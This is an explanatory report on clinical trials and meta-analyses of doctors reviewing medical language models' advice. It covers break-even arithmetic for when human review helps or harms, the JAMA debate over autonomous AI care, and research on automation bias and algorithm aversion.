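The second trial also included some questions about diagnosis, and on those the doctors with GPT-4 gained 12.1 points, compared with 6.1 on management decisions. The two trials therefore don't establish that GPT-4 helps with treatment but not with diagnosis. Barone and colleagues suggest that the results may have differed because of the tasks, the information available, the scoring or the way doctors interacted with the model. The difference could also be due to chance. The confidence intervals overlap, so a true benefit of about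 5 points would be compatible with both results, although points on the two rubrics are not quite equivalent.

GPT-4 is now an old model. OpenAI's o1, which researchers tested without doctors, scored 89% on management reasoning, according to a summary table published with the commentary *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026).

### Hard cases from a medical journal

*Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2023), a Google study published in *Nature* in 2025, used 302 diagnostic puzzles from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The model was a version of Google's PaLM 2 with extra training on medical material.

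Twenty specialists in internal medicine took part, and two of them read each case. Each first wrote a list of three to ten possible diagnoses without help. One then revised their list using search engines and other references, and the other could also use the model.

The correct diagnosis appeared in 33.6% of the doctors' unaided lists, 44.4% of the lists they made with search, and 51.7% of those they made with the model. It appeared in 59.1% of the model's own lists, even though the doctors could see the images and laboratory tables and the model received only the text.

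Some of these cases had been online for years, so the model might have seen the answers during training. The researchers searched its training data and found no overlap with the 65 cases published from 2022 onwards. On those, the model scored 55.4%, doctors with the model 52.3% and doctors with search 46.2%. The order was the same as for the full set of cases, but the gaps were smaller.

These diseases are unusual. Like other vignettes, the reports are tidier than real records and include enough clues for a specialist to work out the answer.

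### GPT-5 and kidney disease

The newest model tested in these trials is GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) recruited 97 participants, most of them kidney specialists working in France. The participants completed 556 evaluations of complex kidney cases in total.

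The 44 people in the control group answered without AI. The other 53 gave their own diagnoses, saw suggestions that GPT-5 had produced in advance, and could then change their answers. An answer counted as correct if any of the three diagnoses was right.

The control group was correct in 37.2% of evaluations and the GPT-5 group in 57.5%. GPT-5 alone scored 77.1%. Participants' first choices were also right more often with GPT-5 (51.5%) than without it (33.0%).

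In the GPT-5 group, accuracy rose from 25.4% before the suggestions to 57.5% after them. This 32-point rise probably overstates the benefit, because the group's initial answers were worse than the control group's. Perhaps some participants put less effort into a first answer they knew they could change. The 20-point difference between the groups is a better estimate.

The kidney specialists in the control group had no other resources to consult. In the Google study, search alone raised doctors' scores by about 11 points, so GPT-5 might have shown a smaller advantage if the control group had been able to look things up. Participation was voluntary and unpaid, and many people did not finish all ten cases, but the benefit was similar among those who did.

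| Trial | Model (year released) | What the score measures | Doctors without the model | Doctors with the model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, diagnosis | GPT-4 (2023) | Points on a reasoning rubric | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Goh and colleagues, treatment | GPT-4 (2023) | Points on a management rubric | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| McDuff and colleagues | PaLM 2, medically trained (2023) | Correct diagnosis among up to ten | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |
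| Bentegeac and colleagues | GPT-5 (2025) | Correct diagnosis among up to three | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |

Doctors without the model had search engines and other references in the first three trials and nothing in the fourth. The scores in different rows measure different things, so the table does not show, for example, that GPT-4 was better than GPT-5.

#### Advice during a consultation

In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), doctors had to ask for the facts of the case, which the other four trials gave them in writing. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with a simulated patient that answered only what they asked. In some consultations, an assistant built on GPT-4o listened and displayed possible diagnoses and further questions to ask.

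The correct diagnosis was among the doctors' top three in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. The assistant's only information came from the conversation, so if a doctor failed to ask about a key symptom, the assistant would have lacked it too. As in the kidney trial, doctors working without the assistant could not look anything up. One of the researchers works for the company that makes the assistant.

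### Pooled results

*The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy* (Tretow, Schwebel and colleagues, 2025) combined 15 studies with 498 doctors and 7,274 case evaluations. Doctors with a model did better on average, with a Hedges' g of 0.20 (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.29). Hedges' g is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of scores, which lets researchers combine studies that used different scales.

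An effect of 0.20 is fairly small. If scores follow a bell curve, the average doctor with a model would do better than about 58% of doctors without one. In the GPT-4 treatment trial, where scores had a standard deviation of about 16 points, an effect of this size would be roughly 3 points. The analysis covered studies published up to June 2025, before GPT-5 came out.

Two meta-analyses from 2026 also found that clinicians with a model did better on average on several measures of diagnosis. One, led by Guoyong Wang, covered clinical medicine in general, and the other, led by Mingyang Chen, covered diagnosis and triage. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), who review both in *AI CONSILIUM*, note that the size of the benefit varied with the model, the study design and the type of case, and that there is a substantial risk of publication bias, which arises when studies with disappointing results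 are less likely to be published. If that happened here, the true average benefit is smaller than the published one.

Randomised trials make up a tiny part of the research on medical language models. Chen, Alyakin and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine*, found 4,609 clinical studies published between January 2022 and September 2025. According to Bentegeac and colleagues, only 19 of those using real-world data were randomised trials. Models beat humans in 33% of head-to-head comparisons, and did so less often when the tasks were more realistic and the clinicians more experienced. The table's high scores for models acting alone are therefore not typical of the wider literature, although much of that literature tested models that are now obsolete.

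### Why doctors with a model often score below it

Doctors in the kidney trial scored 57.5%, but they would have scored about 77% if they had copied GPT-5's suggestions.

#### Poor prompting

Goh and colleagues suggest that the doctors in their diagnosis trial may not have known how to get good answers from GPT-4. This is plausible, since 14 of the 50 had used such a model at most once. But the trial provides very little evidence about whether experience helped, because the confidence intervals are wide. Access to GPT-4 raised scores by an estimated 5 points (confidence interval −7 to 16) among doctors who used such a model more than once a month, and lowered them by an estimated half a point (−8 to 7) among the rest.

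Training might solve the problem. Qazi and colleagues, in *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, ran a trial with 60 doctors who had all taken a course on using AI. Those with a model scored 71.4% and those without one 42.6%, a much larger difference than in the American trials. However, because everyone took the course, the trial can't show how much the training added. It also took place in a lower-middle-income country, and the doctors without a model had plenty of room to improve.

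Two of the other trials give better evidence on prompting because they removed most or all of the need for it. In the Google study, the software loaded the case in advance and offered a suitable opening question asking for the ten most likely diagnoses and the reasons for them. Doctors still scored 7 points below the model. In the kidney trial, participants didn't write prompts at all, and the gap was 20 points. Poor prompting may have held doctors back in the first GPT-4 trial, but it cannot explain these results.

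#### Ignored advice

The kidney trial recorded participants' answers before and after each suggestion, so it shows how they responded to correct suggestions. In 178 evaluations, the participant was wrong at first and GPT-5 was right. The participant changed to a correct answer in 85 of these. In the other 93, the participant's answer was still wrong after the correct diagnosis appeared on the screen.

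Bentegeac and colleagues call this a failure of uptake, and it is the best-supported explanation for the gap in their trial. It is easier to recognise afterwards because, at the time, a doctor who suspects one disease and reads a suggestion of another knows only that the two disagree. Caution about the suggestions gave little protection in this trial, though, since only one of the 69 initially correct answers became wrong after an incorrect suggestion from GPT-5.

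The way a model presents its advice also affects how much doctors benefit. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a 2026 experiment on radiology cases, found that doctors with advice did better overall than doctors without it. But a standard answer improved accuracy by only 5.0 points and a list of possible diagnoses by 2.5, and neither gain was statistically significant, so most of the benefit must have come from a different form of explanation. The order of opinions may matter too, although in a trial by Everett and colleagues doctors scored below the model whether they gave their opinion before or after the model gave its own.

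People using a model sometimes outperform the model alone. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (2026), 68 students worked on three cases of joint and immune disease. Those with ChatGPT-4o named the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without it, and they did better than ChatGPT-4o alone. Students may be more willing than experienced doctors to give up a first impression, which would fit the idea that ignored advice causes the gap. With only three cases, though, the score for the model alone could easily have been higher or lower.

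#### Rubrics that reward thorough answers

A model can write a long, complete answer in seconds, while a doctor with an hour for six cases may write down only the main points. If the rubric gives credit for every relevant point, the model will score higher even when both reach the same diagnosis.

In the first GPT-4 trial, up to 12 of the rubric's 19 points were for listing findings for and against the three diagnoses, and at most two were for the final diagnosis. A doctor who identified the disease but listed only the most telling findings could lose about three points, which is the difference between 76% and 92%.

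In the treatment trial, longer answers scored higher, by about 0.3 points for every 100 characters. Adjusting for length reduced the benefit of GPT-4 from 6.5 points to 3.7, so more than 40% of the benefit was associated with longer answers. Some of that 40% may still be real improvement, which the adjustment would remove. For example, if GPT-4 reminds a doctor to ask whether the patient can get to a follow-up appointment, the answer becomes both longer and better.

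Doctors lost no points for wrong statements under the same rubric, so they could add doubtful suggestions from GPT-4 without lowering their scores. To check whether the scores hid any danger, the researchers also rated the potential harm of each answer. They judged that 7.7% of answers written with GPT-4 could cause severe harm, compared with 7.5% of those written without it, so access to GPT-4 apparently made little difference to safety.

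List length mattered in the Google study as well. Doctors named an average of 6.9 diagnoses after using search and 7.6 after using the model, while the researchers asked the model for at least ten. A longer list is more likely to include the right answer. When only the top diagnosis counted, doctors with the model were right in 25.2% of cases and doctors with search in 24.3%, so almost all of the 7-point benefit disappeared. The model alone was right in 29.2%, so it still outperformed both groups of doctors, but by a smaller margin.

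A longer list of diagnoses could help a patient by leading the doctor to test for a rare disease in time to treat it, but it could also lead the doctor to order a series of tests that the patient does not need. A score for the top ten diagnoses counts the first outcome as a success but leaves out the harm from unneeded tests.

Newer models also seem to be better at listing possible diagnoses than at choosing between them. Bokov and colleagues had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, write second opinions on published cases. One of the eight, gpt-oss-120b, then graded all the reports, including its own, on a scale calibrated against doctors' ratings. About 81% of the reports got full marks for their list of possible diagnoses, but 63% of the scores for the final conclusion were 0 or 1 out of 3. Rubrics that give most of their points for lists and supporting evidence therefore test what models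 do best.

Thoroughness explains much less of the gap in the kidney trial, where nobody could submit more than three diagnoses. The participants who saw GPT-5's suggestions gained only 6 points from their second and third choices combined and scored almost 20 points lower than GPT-5.

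## When human review improves on the model and when it makes it worse

A reviewer can correct a model's wrong answer or turn a right answer into a wrong one. The Shanghai pharmacists mostly corrected wrong answers and did better than their model, while the participants in the kidney trial did much worse than GPT-5. Simple arithmetic shows how good a reviewer must be to correct more answers than they spoil.

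### The break-even point

Let *a* be the share of cases in which the model is right. The rescue rate, *r*, is the share of the model's wrong answers that the reviewer puts right. The harmful override rate, *h*, is the share of its right answers that the reviewer turns into wrong ones. After review, the correct answers are the right ones that the reviewer left alone plus the wrong ones that the reviewer fixed:

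reviewed accuracy = *a*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *a*)*r*

Since the model alone scores *a*, review changes accuracy by (1 − *a*)*r* − *ah*. This is a gain only if

*r* ÷ *h* > *a* ÷ (1 − *a*)

The right-hand side is the number of correct answers the model gives for each wrong one. It is 9 for a model that is 90% accurate and 49 for one that is 98% accurate. A more accurate model leaves reviewers with fewer errors to fix and more correct answers that they could change to wrong ones.

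The table works through 1,000 cases with a reviewer who catches 40% of the model's errors.

| Model right | Harmful override rate | Errors fixed | Right answers spoiled | Accuracy after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3% | 40 | 27 | 91.3% |
| 90% | 5% | 40 | 45 | 89.5% |
| 98% | 3% | 8 | about 29 | about 95.9% |

A reviewer who changes 3% of a model's right answers to wrong ones still raises the weaker model's score by 1.3 points, but lowers the stronger model's by about 2.1 points. To avoid lowering the stronger model's score, the reviewer could change no more than about one right answer in 120 to a wrong one.

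The requirement is much looser on harder tasks. In the NHS evaluation, gpt-oss-120b was fully correct for 46.9% of patients, so a reviewer would improve on the model by correcting wrong answers at more than 0.88 times the rate at which they spoil right ones. Even a reviewer who did both at the same rate would help.

In the kidney trial, GPT-5 was right about 77% of the time, so the threshold was about 3.4. Participants who saw its suggestions were right 57.5% of the time. Even if they corrected none of its errors, they must have been wrong in roughly a quarter of the evaluations where GPT-5 was right. Many of these participants kept their own first answer, which the formula still counts as a harmful override because the model alone would have been right.

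#### A reviewer can be weaker than the model and still help

A reviewer who overrides the model selectively can improve on its accuracy even if she is less accurate than it when working alone. The Shanghai pharmacists were less accurate than their model on their own, but they raised its score because they corrected ten of its errors and changed only one right answer to a wrong one. A doctor who always substitutes her own judgment improves on the model only if she is more accurate than it, because the reviewed accuracy is then just her own.

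The effect of review therefore depends on which cases the reviewer sees. Suppose a model is right in 980 of 1,000 cases, and software flags 100 doubtful cases that contain 12 of the 20 errors. The model is right in 88% of the flagged cases, so the threshold there is about 7. A reviewer with a rescue rate of 40% and a harmful override rate of 3% would fix about five errors in those cases and wrongly overturn about three right answers. In the other 900 cases, the same reviewer would fix about three errors and wrongly overturn about 27 right answers. Reviewing only the flagged cases raises accuracy from 98% to 98.2%, while reviewing all 1,000 lowers it to 95.9%.

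This depends on software finding the doubtful cases and on the reviewer doing equally well in both groups. The two rates may also change as a model improves. Its remaining errors may be harder to spot, which would lower the rescue rate. Clinicians who learn that the model is nearly always right may overrule it less, which would lower both rates.

#### Why small trials cannot settle the question

Rare harmful overrides are hard to measure. If a study finds none among *n* right answers, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, by a standard rule for 95% confidence. For the model that is 98% right, a reviewer who rescues 40% of errors needs a harmful override rate below about 0.8% to improve on the model. To establish that, researchers would need about 370 right answers with no harmful overrides. They would also need a good estimate of the rescue rate, and 1,000 cases would give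 them only 20 errors to estimate it from. No study described so far was large enough to do this for a model that accurate.

### When some errors do more harm than others

The formula gives every error the same weight. But recommending an anti-inflammatory painkiller to the 76-year-old woman with kidney disease could lead to a hospital admission, while telling her to take a tablet in the evening when the morning would be slightly better would probably do her no harm.

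To allow for this, multiply each side of the calculation by the average harm of the errors involved. Review reduces total harm if

(1 − *a*) × *r* × (average harm of the errors fixed) > *a* × *h* × (average harm of the errors introduced)

For the model that is 98% right, the errors the same reviewer fixes must be, on average, at least 3.7 times as harmful as the errors the reviewer introduces.

Suppose that four of this model's 20 errors would cause severe injury and 16 would cause minor harm, and that we count each severe injury as 100 times as bad as a minor harm. The reviewer catches three of the severe errors and five of the minor ones, but also changes 29 right answers to wrong ones, each of which would cause minor harm.

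| | Severe errors | Minor errors | Accuracy | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 4 | 16 | 98.0% | 416 |
| After review | 1 | 40 | 95.9% | 140 |

Review doubles the number of errors but prevents three of the four severe injuries, so most patients would presumably prefer review. But this result depends on how much harm the overrides cause. If just three of the 29 spoiled answers caused severe injury, there would again be four severe injuries, and total harm would rise to 437.

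Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) also write, in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, that in radiology and bail decisions it may be worth including people who can reduce rare but very costly errors, even if AI is more accurate and cheaper on average. They suggest scoring systems by the expected cost of each kind of error.

It is uncertain whether clinicians catch the worst errors more often than models do. The Singapore pharmacists' lead over their model on serious errors was too small to settle this, and some dangerous advice, such as the NHS model's advice on methotrexate, is hard to reject.

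### What experiments on people and AI have found

Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and AI performed separately and together. The researchers tested whether the combination beat people alone and, as a stricter test, whether it beat whichever of the two did better alone.

The combination beat people alone by a Hedges' g of 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), a medium to large effect. But it did worse than whichever of the two performed better alone, with a g of −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07).

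The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people did, the combination outperformed both (effect size g = 0.46), but when the AI did, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54).

Two tasks from one study in the analysis illustrate this. The AI was 73% accurate at both, which put the break-even threshold at 2.7. People classifying pictures of birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. People spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, 4 points below the AI's own score. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If so, skill raises the rescue rate and lowers the harmful override rate.

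This is an average, and results vary widely around it. The Shanghai pharmacists are an exception. The comparison is also slightly biased against combinations, because researchers use the higher of two scores as the standard to beat, and that score will sometimes be high by luck.

Few of the 106 experiments were clinical; Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) counts "at least 20" in medicine. Most used older kinds of AI that sort cases into categories, and the search for studies ended only months after ChatGPT's release. In about 85% of the comparisons, people chose from a fixed set of options. Where they had to create something, such as a text or an image, people and AI together did somewhat better than either alone (g = 0.19), although this could be due to chance. Writing a treatment plan has something in common with both kinds of task.

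#### Newer experiments with generative AI

The same researchers have since built a system in which AI agents find new experiments, read them and update the analysis. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports its results as of October 2026, from 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35, 95% confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). When the researchers left out experiments with unusual results, this shortfall shrank to g = −0.20.

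Only 54 of the 451 experiments measured the AI alone, so we can't tell from the rest whether a person improved on it. The experiments also extend well beyond medicine, and the gains counted include writing speed as well as accuracy.

Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. The earlier analysis had only three experiments of this kind, too few to show a clear effect. The new finding is a correlation, and experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. It does fit the arithmetic, though, because a clinician who handles the parts that the model does badly has fewer correct answers to change to wrong ones.

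Medical Economics also describes a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, in which teams of doctors and AI did not outperform medical AI alone. This leaves open whether the teams did worse than the AI or about as well. If clinician review makes no difference on average, a hospital might still keep it to catch rare severe errors.

### The argument for removing the reviewer

In August 2026, the medical journal *JAMA* published an opinion article called *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* In it, Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla argue that models already match or beat doctors at the thinking parts of medicine, that the gap will widen, and that human review will then make care worse. They expect autonomous AI to be ready for "some, maybe many" clinical workflows by 2030.

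Emanuel is a bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania and a former White House adviser on health policy, and Baker-Butler is a research fellow there. The other two authors have a commercial interest in the conclusion. Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, which provides primary care online. His father, Vinod Khosla, is a venture capitalist with investments in Curai and OpenAI. These interests are a good reason to check how the authors chose and interpreted their evidence, though they don't make the argument wrong.

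#### Models match or beat doctors

Emanuel and colleagues name five tasks: getting relevant information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease. They reviewed research published since January 2024.

In a study of information-gathering, physicians rated Google's AMIE, a model built for medical conversation, well above primary care doctors across 159 simulated consultations. According to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), AMIE prescribed appropriate treatment in 90% of cases in that study and the doctors in 37%. In another study, which involved choosing tests, a Microsoft system reached the right diagnosis about four times as often as doctors in 56 difficult cases and spent 19% less on tests. The doctors could not consult colleagues, textbooks or the internet.

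For diagnosis, they report that OpenAI's o3 put the correct answer first in 60% of 377 complex cases, compared with 15.9% for 20 internists on 302 of those cases. The internists' figure appears to come from the Google study in the previous section, which had the same numbers of doctors and cases. If so, those doctors were working without any help. Even the doctors in that study who could use search engines scored far below 60%, so the model's lead would still be very large.

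In a randomised trial, people with type 2 diabetes who used a voice-based AI to adjust their insulin reached the best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. However, adjusting one drug towards a measurable target is much simpler than managing twelve medicines.

The paper acknowledges that most of its evidence comes from simulations and that doctors matched or beat AI in a few recent studies, including some on cases with unusual features. It makes an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten doctors. It also sets aside a meta-analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of them used older versions of ChatGPT. That objection is fair, but it applies equally to the GPT-4 trial the paper uses to argue that doctors make a model's results worse.

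#### The gap will widen

The article gives two reasons to expect this. Models are improving quickly, and doctors may lose skills they hand over to AI (deskilling). Researchers have already reported deskilling among specialists who had become used to AI assistance during colonoscopies.

The first reason is strong. Most of the reviewed studies tested models older than the current generation, and many did so without setting them up for the clinical task, so the published scores probably understate what models can do now. The evidence for deskilling is thinner. If deskilling is widespread, it will also make doctors worse reviewers, because doctors who have lost diagnostic skill will catch fewer of the model's mistakes.

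#### Review then makes results worse

Emanuel and colleagues base this step on the 106 experiments and on clinical comparisons such as the first GPT-4 trial, where the model alone outscored the doctors who used it. They blame bad overrides partly on algorithm aversion, a tendency to distrust a computer's advice even when it is known to be more accurate.

In Southwick's interview *Ezekiel Emanuel* (2026), Emanuel argues that if AI is right 99.9% of the time, doctors who correct it are more likely to introduce an error than to find one. At that accuracy, the formula gives a threshold of 999. In 10,000 cases the model would make 10 errors, and a reviewer who caught four of them would improve on the model only if they spoiled no more than three of the 9,990 right answers. Few people could work that carefully. But the studies in the article don't show models performing complex clinical tasks at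 anything near 99.9% accuracy, and at lower accuracy a reviewer can spoil many more right answers and still improve the results.

The GPT-4 trial is also a poor test of review. Its doctors wrote their own answers with a chatbot available, rather than deciding whether to change a finished answer from GPT-4, and the scoring rewarded long answers. The kidney trial came closer to a real review, and it supports Emanuel and colleagues. The Shanghai study came closer still, and its reviewers improved on a model that was better than they were. So review has harmed a superior model in many experiments, but it does not always do so.

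The article also draws a parallel with chess. Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and an unaided human last beat an unaided computer in 2005. By 2017, computers alone had overtaken even the best teams of humans and computers. If those dates are right, there was a period when people could no longer beat computers but could still improve their play. Medicine may go through a similar period, in some specialties before others, though nobody knows how long it would last. Chess also differs from medicine in that both players can see the whole board and soon learn who won.

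### Replies from doctors

In the best-known replies, critics mostly discuss whether models are better at the work doctors do and whether accuracy at separate tasks is the right thing to compare. They write much less about the claim that review makes a better model worse, and one of them largely accepts it.

#### Better task scores may not mean better care

In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji disputes the premise that models outperform doctors, or at least the conclusion that Emanuel and colleagues draw from it. He points to decades of efforts to improve the quality of hospitals and clinics. Health services picked processes that seemed to lead to good results, measured them, and rewarded improvement. Some of those processes did help patients, but others became widespread despite weak evidence. The measures also often left out things patients care about, such as trust and communication.

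Ranji argues that studies of AI risk the same mistake when they measure processes, such as asking more questions, choosing the right test and following a guideline. He cites a randomised trial in Kenyan clinics where a model improved the diagnoses and treatment plans that clinicians recorded but did not reduce treatment failure. Before AI replaces doctors or teams, he wants comparisons in real care that measure patients' outcomes, safety and experience, as well as unintended effects.

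This is a strong objection to claiming that autonomous care is already better, but it does not show that care with a reviewer is better, because the Kenyan clinicians were working in co-pilot mode. The cardiologist Eric Topol also called the article's claim unproven. Emanuel agrees that models need testing in real clinics, and told Southwick that such studies are rare because the regulatory, liability and payment rules they depend on do not yet exist.

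#### Patients do not arrive as written cases

Robert Wachter, a physician whose book *A Giant Leap* argues that the best care will come from doctors aided by AI, accepts more of the *JAMA* article than the other critics do. He agrees that AI will often beat doctors at diagnosis and management when given a well-organised set of facts, and that doctors who intervene may sometimes hinder it.

He first objects to the premise that models can already do the whole job. Patients often don't know which of their symptoms matter, so somebody has to draw out the important facts. He cites an Oxford study in which a model was much worse at diagnosis when members of the public described a case to it than when it received a written vignette.

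*Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026) includes a response from Emanuel and Baker-Butler, who point out that participants in the Oxford study were passing on someone else's symptoms, not their own. One participant turned "the worst headache" of a person's life into a bad headache. A real patient talking directly to a model would be less likely to lose that detail, though patients also leave things out.

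They also cite a study by Zeltzer of 461 real online visits. An AI interviewed each patient and recommended treatment, and then a doctor with access to its advice made a separate recommendation. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* reports, apparently from this study, that the doctor and the AI disagreed in 199 cases. In 111 of those, at least one recommendation was inadequate or potentially harmful. The worse recommendation came from the doctor 71 times and from the AI 40 times.

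If the doctors were acting as reviewers, they made roughly 71 harmful overrides and 40 rescues, which supports the *JAMA* paper's conclusion with evidence from real patients. However, the doctors had access to the advice but may not have read it. The visits were also for common acute complaints, and an ordinary sore throat is a much easier problem than the case of the woman on twelve medicines.

Wachter now says that AI will eventually learn to make sense of a messy real case, so this first objection is temporary. His second will last longer. He compares doctors to a hotel doorman. A hotel that installs an automatic door may discover too late that the doorman also greeted guests, hailed taxis and kept an eye on the street. Doctors also do more than diagnose and choose treatments, and he expects patients to keep valuing that other work as AI improves. This challenges the conclusion that the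 most accurate care is the best care.

Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that a doorman's mistakes, unlike a doctor's, don't kill anyone. They write that doctors misdiagnose about 12 million cases a year and that between 15% and 35% of older people living outside institutions receive drugs that experts consider inappropriate for their age. These figures are a good reason to change how doctors work now, but they describe doctors working without a model, so they don't show whether a doctor should keep reviewing a model's decisions. A clinic also doesn't have to choose between a model's accuracy and a doctor's company, since a doctor could talk to patients and examine them without having the power to change every decision.

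#### Medicine as more than a set of tasks

The American Medical Association uses the term "augmented intelligence" to stress that AI should assist doctors. The American College of Physicians, the professional body for internists, holds that AI "should be limited to a supportive role in clinical decision-making". Both positions rule out letting a model make complex clinical decisions alone, however accurate it is.

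In August 2026, the AMA and the Digital Medicine Society published a framework that gives doctors the job of weighing evidence, uncertainty and competing risks in light of each patient's circumstances and goals. For the kidney patient, a model might correctly calculate that tramadol is risky, but the decision to stop it also depends on how much pain she would accept to avoid that risk.

John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, disputes the premise that models outperform doctors, partly because of the evidence offered for it. He said that some of the studies cited in the JAMA paper were simulations, not blinded trials, and that some even contradicted the paper's conclusions (IT之家, *《美国医学会杂志》一论文称AI已超越人类医生，引发行业反对*, 2026, drawing on coverage by *Wired*). His example was a February 2026 study, probably the Oxford one, in which most patients had trouble getting the medical advice they needed from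 a chatbot.

His other argument is that the five tasks together do not make up the practice of medicine. "Is simply performing a diagnostic test the practice of medicine?" he asked in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*. He also doubted that anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency department. A patient's preference is a legitimate reason to keep a doctor involved, but it could change, and it is not evidence that a doctor's review makes treatment safer.

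The AMA has an interest too, since its members' work and income are at stake, but its position matches how most doctors now use AI. In an AMA survey from March 2026, 81% of doctors said they used AI at work. EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* reports that 30% of those users used it to create treatment plans and only 17% to help with diagnosis.

Parsons and Rodman, two physicians who helped run the first GPT-4 trial, wrote in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in October 2026 that AI increasingly matches or surpasses doctors at diagnosis. They still want clinicians to remain accountable for treatment, according to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), because someone has to weigh the patient's circumstances, accept the risk and take responsibility for the outcome. The formula cannot settle that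 argument because it measures only whether decisions are right. But clinicians could be accountable without approving every case, by answering for the rule under which a model acts, the cases it must refer to a person, and the checks on its results.

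## Why clinicians accept wrong advice and reject right advice

Accepting wrong advice lowers a reviewer's rescue rate, and rejecting right advice raises her harmful override rate. Reducing both mistakes at once is hard because a doctor who becomes warier of a model may reject more of its right advice as well as more of its wrong advice.

### Accepting wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking. Researchers first described it in aviation and later found it among clinicians using decision support software. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) describes a 2010 review in which Parasuraman and Manzey traced it to how people divide their attention. A busy person has little reason to check a system that is nearly always right.

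*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites research in which the bias grew as advice became harder to verify. A pharmacist can look up one dose in a minute, but checking a model's whole plan for a patient on twelve medicines might take as long as writing a new plan.

Anchoring is the undue influence of the first opinion a person considers, whether it comes from software, a colleague or herself. Suppose the invented 76-year-old woman with kidney disease is drowsy, and the model suggests an infection. A doctor who reads this before examining her may order a urine test and take longer to consider tramadol as the cause. It is anchoring if the doctor settles on infection because she considered it first, and automation bias if she does so because the software is usually right.

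The two are difficult to tell apart in practice. The same paper describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice made participants less accurate under either label, so at least part of the effect does not depend on believing that the advice came from an AI.

The largest measured effect of wrong advice comes from mammography. Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the advice, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3%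 and 45.5%.

These drops overstate the harm of bad advice compared with no advice, because the higher figures include the benefit of seeing a correct suggestion. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the AI was simulated, so the experiment measured how radiologists respond to advice they think comes from software.

#### Planted errors in a language model's advice

A trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 tested more directly how doctors respond to errors in a language model's advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors first took a 20-hour course on using AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. They then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, using their usual resources and, if they wished, recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put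 errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

Doctors who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9%, and those who received the flawed set scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with the error-free set and 76.1% with the flawed set.

These averages include the three cases in which the researchers inserted no errors. If the errors had no effect on those cases, the loss on the other three was about twice as large, or 28 points. Only about 70% of participants consulted GPT-4o, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the loss was probably larger still among doctors who read the recommendations.

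The trial had no group without a model, so part of the 14-point difference may reflect the loss of good advice, and the trial cannot show whether doctors did worse with the flawed set than they would have with no advice. Every doctor took the course, so training did not prevent the problem, but the trial cannot show whether it reduced it.

The trial had errors in half of its cases, far more than a doctor would meet with a good model today, so its result could be too high or too low as a guide to practice. Fewer errors would mislead fewer doctors in total, but a doctor who hasn't seen a mistake for a month may be less likely to notice the next one.

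### Rejecting right advice

Doctors also ignore good advice, as many participants in the kidney trial did with GPT-5's correct diagnoses.

One explanation is algorithm aversion, which Emanuel and his co-authors blame for bad overrides. According to Medical Economics, they report that about 75% of studies on the topic have found it, and that it is strongest among highly trained experts, including physicians. A single visible mistake can cause it. *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, 2025) describes how users can quickly and persistently lose trust in software after it makes an error, even if it still outperforms people overall.

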